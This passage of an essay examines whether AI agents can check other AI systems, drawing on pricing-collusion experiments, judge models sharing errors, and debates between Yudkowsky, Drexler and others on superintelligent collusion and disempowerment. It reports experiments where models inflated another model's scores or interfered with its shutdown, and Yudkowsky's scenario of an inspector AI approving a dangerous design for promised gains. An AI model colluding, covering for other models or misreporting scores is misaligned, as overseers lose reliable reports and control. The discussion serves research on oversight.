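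These markets had only two sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. Groups of three charged 36% more, but groups of four charged only 11% more and groups of five 3%. Collusion also weakened when one agent was less patient than the other, and it broke down when a language model faced an older type of pricing algorithm that couldn't interpret its signals.

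Lee instead varied the models. He put the cheapest models from four companies in a market with four sellers and ran each combination 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. The last column of the table shows how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

| Models setting the prices | Average price | Share of the gain from collusion |
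|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

GPT's customers did badly despite its low score. Its prices drifted so high that sellers lost too many sales, which hurt the sellers too. Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. None of the differences between mixed and unmixed markets is statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing seven mixtures, although the market with one of each model looks much more competitive.

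Punishment doesn't fully explain these high prices. Once a market had settled, Claude and Gemini cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, so a rival could often have undercut them safely. Shared habits may explain more. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude agent at 2.50, so copies of the same model started at the same price without communicating. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, well above the most profitable level. The agents described this as stable cooperation, but they were all making the same mistake.

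These are all small simulated markets, but there is some evidence from real ones. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations that found profit margins rose where two local competitors both adopted pricing software, but not where only one did. That software wasn't based on language models. Fish and colleagues write that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, has also reported that language models colluded when they could communicate.

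Customers' agents could in principle break up collusion by searching for the one seller that charges less, but they may also become targets of collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which a platform and its sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Their strategies reinforced each other and left the shoppers worse off, even though the platform and the sellers never made an agreement.

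### Do models favour other models?

An auditing agent might also be lenient toward the system it audits because the two are alike. Goel and colleagues had nine models, working without an answer key, grade 39 models' answers to more than 8,000 questions. The judges gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test. Controlling for the models' accuracy did not remove the pattern.

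This can happen without loyalty between models. A judge model that has wrongly learned that a drug is unsafe for children will mark the same mistake as correct in anyone's answer. For the patient, though, the result is much the same as favouritism. If the insurer's system and the patient's assistant are wrong in the same way about when a scan is necessary, the assistant will judge the refusal to be correct.

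Other experiments in 2026 gave models tasks that could lead to another model being shut down. Researchers reported that some models inflated the other's scores or interfered with the shutdown. These scenarios are artificial, and may have prompted the models to act out familiar stories about machines that stick together. A model might also avoid deleting anything that looks valuable, whether or not it is an AI. A stronger test of loyalty would replace the other model with a human employee or an ordinary database and check whether the protection disappeared. Whatever the result, the original behaviour would be a problem for anyone who relied on one model to report another.

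### Would far more capable systems unite?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a balance of power among superintelligent AIs would not protect people. In point 34, he describes a world shared by humanity and 20 superintelligences with different goals. He expects the superintelligences to cooperate with each other and leave people out, because people can't reason reliably about such systems' code and so can't take part in their agreements.

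Point 35 concerns attempts to use one AI to check another. Suppose one AI designs a machine and a second AI, with entirely different goals, inspects the design. The designer could commit to sharing its eventual gains with any inspector that lets a dangerous design through. If the inspector could verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it would have a reason to approve it. They wouldn't need to deal with each other again, so the discount factor that limits ordinary collusion wouldn't matter.

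The engineer Eric Drexler replied in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people can choose how they build and use such systems. Collusion is easier among a few similar agents that know each other's situation and expect to meet again. Developers could instead give limited tasks to many different systems, so that a conspiracy would have to include every system able to expose it.

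Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, lists more specific measures from Drexler's earlier work. Several systems would compete to propose answers, and varied critics would look for flaws. Each system would be a fixed copy with no memory of earlier tasks, so it couldn't return a favour or punish a betrayal. It would also receive only the information it needed for the current task. McCluskey thinks the added burden is manageable, but doubts that typical developers would accept it unless many people worried about collusion. He gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with superintelligent advice.

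McCluskey was mainly responding to *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. The book is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, and predicts that a variety of AIs will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution and that people will do well as long as all interactions are voluntary. McCluskey objects that the constitution works only because politicians can collude only to a limited extent. AIs might be better at colluding, since they could exchange much richer information than words and negotiate contracts within seconds.

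He also doubts that a rule of voluntary interaction would protect people. Cats have trained humans to feed them and take them to the vet, but they have no say when humans cooperate to have them neutered. It also isn't clear what counts as voluntary. If enough AIs ran on Earth, their waste heat could make the planet hard to live on without people having agreed to it.

But McCluskey doesn't fully accept Yudkowsky's argument either. He says AIs may not have goals that can be written down and merged, and may be unable to tell whether another AI is lying about the code it runs. He thinks AIs at roughly human level are unlikely to cooperate this closely, because evolution made people good at modelling other people and developers probably won't select AIs for the same skill. He expects the truth to be somewhere between Yudkowsky's view and the Foresight Institute's, and finds the uncertainty frightening.

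The research on shared errors applies most directly to Drexler's proposal. The AI critics in it protect people only if at least one notices the problem and reports it, and models from different companies often miss the same things. The research also applies to another idea that McCluskey considers, in which people build a huge number of AIs, each with slightly wrong values and equal bargaining power. If the mistakes were independent, they would cancel out, and the AIs' combined values would match people's. McCluskey calls this wildly optimistic. The evidence on factual errors supports his doubt, though nobody has shown that errors in values overlap to the same degree.

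The pricing experiments show that AI agents can cooperate without an agreement or any instruction to do so. They also show that this cooperation can be fragile, which somewhat supports Drexler's view. The agents that colluded did so to earn money for their firms, so the experiments provide no evidence that AIs would side with each other against their own principals.

Drexler's measures also require people to keep the systems apart. OpenAI failed to do this with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the systems Yudkowsky has in mind would presumably be harder to keep apart because they are much more capable.

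No current experiment tests the central step in Yudkowsky's argument, that two AIs could verify each other's commitments by reading each other's code. Today's models consist of billions of numbers that even their developers can't interpret well, and no model has shown that it can read another's intentions from them. Researchers could look for early signs of this ability by testing whether one model predicts another's choices better with access to the other's parameters than from behaviour alone.

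## Turning a warning into a consequence

An agent that finds wrongdoing doesn't restrain a powerful AI system until a person or institution with power over the system's operator acts. Suppose several independent agents agree that the insurer's system refuses requests for scans without reading the doctors' notes. The insurer can ignore them all until somebody threatens its money, its customers or its permission to use the system.

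### Leaving, publicity and complaints

The patient could leave for another insurer. An agent can handle most of the switching, and Pattison and colleagues expect agents to help users leave or complain together. But an agent can't make another insurer offer a suitable policy, and leaving doesn't get the scan paid for. The insurer may even benefit from losing a patient who needs expensive care, so losing customers hurts it only if healthy ones leave too.

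Publicity can work faster. Claimable, a company that uses AI to write health insurance appeals for $50 each, sometimes also sends them to executives, politicians and journalists, according to *3rd player enters the AI arms race between payers and health systems* (2026). An agent can write to a hundred journalists in a minute, but it can't make them care, and they will care less if every patient's agent writes to them too.

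A formal complaint obliges somebody to answer. Agents are well suited to this work because they can draft the appeal, attach the right page of the patient's notes and track deadlines. According to POZ, a magazine about living with HIV, many American states also run free programmes that help patients appeal and may intervene if an insurer breaks the rules. But the insurer decides the first appeal. An outside reviewer can overrule it, though a ruling on one scan doesn't end the practice that led to the denial.

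### Courts, regulators and shutdown

A court can order the insurer to pay and to hand over the logs that the patient's agent couldn't see. The agent can find precedents and draft the claim, but it can't appear as the patient's lawyer, and the patient is responsible for whatever the agent files. For a $1,200 scan, a lawsuit may also cost more than the patient could win.

Regulators can examine thousands of refusals at once and change a practice for everybody, including patients who never complained. Agents can give a regulator a well-documented pattern of refusals, but they can't make it open a case. The US government already collects figures on refusals from many insurers, but it has not used them for oversight, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). State regulators receive fuller figures through their national association, but patients'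 agents can't search the full data because the association doesn't publish it.

Shutting down the system is the most drastic response, and only its operator, the AI company behind it or a government can do it. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that a government can quickly stop a model that one company controls, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. A regulator might also hesitate to switch off an insurer's system if that would leave thousands of patients without a decision.

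### Refusals and appeals in health insurance

Health insurance offers the best record of what happens between a refusal and a reversal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that insurers selling plans to individuals through the federal website HealthCare.gov refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks in 2024, or about 85 million claims. Refusal rates ranged from 3% to 36% across insurers.

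Patients appealed at least 262,982 of those refusals, about three in every thousand. Insurers upheld the refusal in 66% of appeals, so appeals reversed about one refusal in a thousand. Patients took at least 5,881 cases to an outside reviewer. KFF couldn't calculate how often they won, because the government withholds small numbers.

Many people don't know they can go further. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34% of people with this kind of insurance believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* cites another reason people don't appeal, which is that the process is too long or too confusing. An agent could tell patients about this right and do most of the paperwork.

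Patients would not necessarily win a third of the other 85 million cases if they appealed. Some of the refusals were for duplicate claims, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave were about medical necessity. Administrative reasons, such as missing information or a late claim, made up 25%, and insurers put 36% under "other". A cheap agent might easily supply a missing form, but it would struggle to contest a refusal explained only as "other".

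These figures cover care that patients had already received. They leave out refusals to approve care in advance, which are common elsewhere. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within the American public health insurance system for older people, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval in 2024, nearly 8% of the total.

The federal figures also don't separate refusals by software from refusals by people, so they don't show how much automation has changed the number of improper refusals. Insurers have said little about how they use AI. In a 2023 statement to a Senate committee, their trade group mentioned using it to find gaps in care and catch fraud and waste, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

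### Do AI-written appeals work?

Claimable reports that about three in four of its users get an insurer's refusal reversed, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. Counterforce Health, a non-profit that writes appeals for free, claims a success rate of 70 to 75%. IntuitionLabs gives a figure of over 80% for Claimable but warns readers to treat such numbers as marketing.

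Both rates are more than double the 34% that patients achieved on HealthCare.gov, but the comparison is unfair. Claimable restricts its model to a curated set of medical studies, laws and earlier appeals, and covers only 28 conditions and 90 treatments, so it may take cases that patients would often win anyway. A better test would give AI-written letters to a random half of patients with similar refusals and compare their results with those of the other half.

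The main benefit of AI may be that more patients appeal, so it could help even if its letters were no better than the ones patients write now. If a patient who would have given up has a 34% chance of winning an appeal for a $1,200 scan, appealing is worth $408 on average, far more than Claimable's fee.

More appeals could also discourage improper refusals, but probably not by themselves. Suppose reviewers reverse every improper refusal that patients appeal. The insurer saves $1,200 whenever a patient gives up and loses $200 in handling costs whenever one appeals. If a share q of patients appeals, the practice makes money as long as

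1,200(1 − q) > 200q

which is true until about 86% of them appeal. If the insurer also had to pay a fine F for each reversal, the practice would stop paying once q passed 1,200/(1,400 + F). With a fine of $10,000, only about 11% of patients would have to appeal. At the present rate of three in a thousand, the fine would have to be nearly $400,000. Agents and penalties therefore work much better together than either does alone.

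### When both sides automate

If patients' agents raised the appeal rate on HealthCare.gov to 10%, insurers would receive about 8.5 million appeals a year, 32 times as many as in 2024. Insurers could answer them with AI. If the same proportion of appeals went to outside review as in 2024, reviewers would face about 190,000 cases instead of about 5,900.

Even a much smaller increase can overwhelm a reviewing body. Suppose it can decide 100 cases a week and 110 arrive. The backlog grows by ten cases a week, so after a year a new case waits over five weeks. If 200 arrive each week, the wait after a year is a year. During that wait, the insurer keeps its money and the patient goes without the scan.

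There is an early version of this in American courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million federal civil filings. The share in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards, and the increase persisted after adjusting for earlier trends. In two categories where the increase was especially large, an analysis of writing style flagged 13.9% of complaints, excluding standard forms, as consistent with AI drafting. That figure is what remained after subtracting the rate of false flags in older complaints.

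*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found the largest increases in types of lawsuit that require a lot of drafting, which fits with AI being a cause. Between the 2019 and 2025 fiscal years, cases with a self-represented party rose by 62%, excluding prisoners' petitions, while other cases fell by 3%. By those figures, the total grew only about 4%. The courts don't seem to be overwhelmed yet, though cases without lawyers may take judges more time, and the figures predate the newest agents. More filings don't mean that more people with good claims are winning.

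A reviewing body could limit appeals by charging for them, but a fee would deter poor patients more than rich insurers. It could use AI to sort cases, but a model that made the same mistakes as the insurer would dismiss the appeals that mattered most. It might be better to group identical refusals and decide them together, so that one careful ruling could settle 10,000 appeals about the same clause.

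Lawmakers could also change who benefits from delay. Federal rules now require certain health plans to decide urgent non-drug requests for approval within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, and to give a specific reason for refusing. If a missed deadline counted as approval, the insurer would have a reason to avoid improper refusals rather than let them pile up.

### What equal lawyers don't equalise

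The law professor Marc Galanter explained why large organisations tend to win in "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974). He distinguished repeat players, such as insurers, which go through many similar disputes, from one-shotters, such as a patient with a single claim. Repeat players usually have better lawyers. But Galanter argued that they would keep important advantages even if both sides had equally good ones. An AI agent removes some of these advantages and hardly touches others:

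| The insurer's advantage | What a single patient's agent changes |
|---|---|
| It has specialists and doesn't have to learn the process each time | A lot, because the agent brings much of this knowledge |
| It learns from past disputes and writes the next policy accordingly | A little, because the agent can explain the policy but not rewrite it |
| It knows the officials who handle its cases | Almost nothing |
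| It has a reputation that makes its threats and promises credible | Almost nothing, since the patient may never return |
| It can accept losses in some cases to do better overall | Almost nothing, since the patient has only one scan at stake |
| It can fight for favourable rules as well as for money | Almost nothing |

The last advantage, choosing which cases get a ruling, may be the most important. Suppose an insurer faces 100 lawsuits over the same clause. It can settle with the ten patients who have the strongest evidence and fight a patient with a weak case in court. The ruling will probably favour the insurer, and its lawyers can then cite it against the remaining patients. A patient with an excellent agent would probably be offered one of the ten settlements, and should usually take it. So better agents for individuals could leave the law worse for patients as a group.

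Galanter discussed one remedy in which one-shotters organise so that they can act as a repeat player. A patients' association could refuse to settle its best case, pay that patient's costs and aim for a ruling that helps everybody. A company like Claimable could also become a repeat player, since it sees thousands of appeals and can learn which arguments work against which insurer. But it would then have interests of its own, and might go easy on one patient's appeal to stay on good terms with an insurer it deals with every day.

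Galanter also saw that overloaded courts favour whichever side can wait longer and push people to settle. Cheap filings could add to that overload and increase an insurer's advantage, even if every patient's agent wrote as well as the insurer's lawyers.

### Legal limits on AI advocates

Anyone who sells an agent for disputes has to obey the laws on advertising and on practising law. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought an advertising case against DoNotPay, which had promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and hadn't hired lawyers to check the quality of the service's legal features.

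The company settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years, DoNotPay may not claim that its service works like a human lawyer or any other professional unless it has reliable evidence, such as objective tests by qualified people.

The order restricts what DoNotPay can say about how well it writes demand letters or helps with small claims, but the company can still do both. This limit is reasonable from a weaker party's point of view, because a patient can't easily tell a good appeal from a bad one that sounds confident. The cost of testing may favour large providers unless a charity or public body runs one shared test.

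Licensing laws could restrict agents much more. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a woman who had settled a disability claim and later wanted to reopen it. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) sets out the insurer's allegations. When her lawyer told her the settlement was final, she asked ChatGPT whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and made at least 44 filings with ChatGPT's help, one of which cited a case that doesn't exist. The insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, abusing the court process and interfering with the settlement, and it is seeking $10 million in punitive damages.

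OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT isn't a person and that the woman had a right to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, as Realtid's *OpenAI slår ifrån sig* reports. But OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for legal advice unless a licensed professional is involved, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

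In October, while the case was still pending, Kalish (2026) pointed out in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that Nippon Life had relied on an older law aimed at unlicensed individuals, even though Illinois has a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services and seems to fit a chatbot company. A ruling for OpenAI might therefore not settle whether the 1917 law applies.

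If AI companies became liable for practising law, they might stop their models from helping with legal disputes. That would hurt people who can't afford lawyers far more than insurers, whose lawyers could still use AI. But if ChatGPT is only a tool and its maker owes nothing for bad advice, the user bears the whole cost of a false citation or a hopeless lawsuit. A middle course would let agents give advice but make their providers liable for careless or disloyal service. In March 2026, New York legislators were considering a narrower bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

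### Who gets to look inside

Outside checkers are gaining some access to AI developers. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed third-party evaluators. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits of large AI developers.

An embedded evaluator could see records and unreleased models that no customer's agent can reach. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face showed how useful such access is, since outsiders couldn't have read the agents' messages without OpenAI's permission. But a company can withdraw a voluntary pledge, and an evaluator who may lose access has a reason to soften criticism. The legally required audit would be harder to refuse, but it is more than a year away.

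Neither measure gives a role to weaker parties or their agents. Both apply to the companies that develop AI, so they may do nothing about an insurer that uses a sound model badly. Patients could benefit indirectly if evaluators published their findings in a form that agents could search. They would benefit more if evaluators had to investigate well-supported complaints from outside, and if patients' groups could choose some of the evaluators. Madison's advice about appointments applies here, because an evaluator chosen by the company it evaluates isn't independent.

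### Will the law still protect people?

All these routes assume that courts and regulators will keep listening to people. The economist Robin Hanson was optimistic about this in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He argued that people who had to move to another country would look for one that kept theft and violence in check, and would care much less whether its people shared their values. He thought people should likewise want robots that obey a mutually acceptable law, whatever values the robots have.

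While robots are not much more capable than people, both sides can gain from trade. Hanson compares people at a later stage, when they have few skills to offer, to retirees living abroad on their savings. They could live comfortably as long as the robots respected their property. His key condition is that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a reader who had doubted Hanson and partly changed her mind, explains why other AIs might stop a powerful AI from taking a person's property, even when that AI could use the property well enough to cover the cost of taking it. If many AIs rely on the same property law, an AI that robs a person also threatens a rule that protects the others.

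The AIs could instead enforce property rights among themselves and deny them to humans. Human societies have often protected the property of the powerful but not of others, and AIs could easily tell people apart from themselves. Young people have a reason to protect retirees because they expect to retire one day, but no AI expects to become human. One reader of Hanson's essay asked about an AI that wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and added that the law would have to prevent any one party from gaining central control. Another wondered why people who could build robots to obey the law wouldn't give them other good values too.

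*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. States need people to pay taxes, work and fight in the army, so a government that treats them too badly weakens itself. If AI did most of the work and supplied most of the revenue and security, the state would lose much of its reason to serve them, even if elections and courts continued. This could happen without any AI seizing power or breaking the law.

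They also doubt that people could rely on one part of society to correct another. Companies that grow rich from AI can influence politics and culture, and through them the rules that companies must follow. In the insurance dispute, the patient might keep a legal right to appeal while the rules grew too complex for people to follow and AI systems decided every case. The patient's agent could still file perfect appeals, but the body receiving them might no longer have any reason to care about patients.

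Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in this scenario drift towards disaster without seriously resisting. He says the scenario includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail all withdraw their money. If enough people expected to lose their influence to AI, they might organise, change the law or come into open conflict over it long before the loss was complete.

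This is a fair criticism of any forecast that simply extends current trends, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. Strikes work because employers need workers, and tax revolts work because governments need money. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions listen to people, people have the best chance of securing rights to appeal AI decisions, and to inspect and shut down AI systems, while those institutions still need them.
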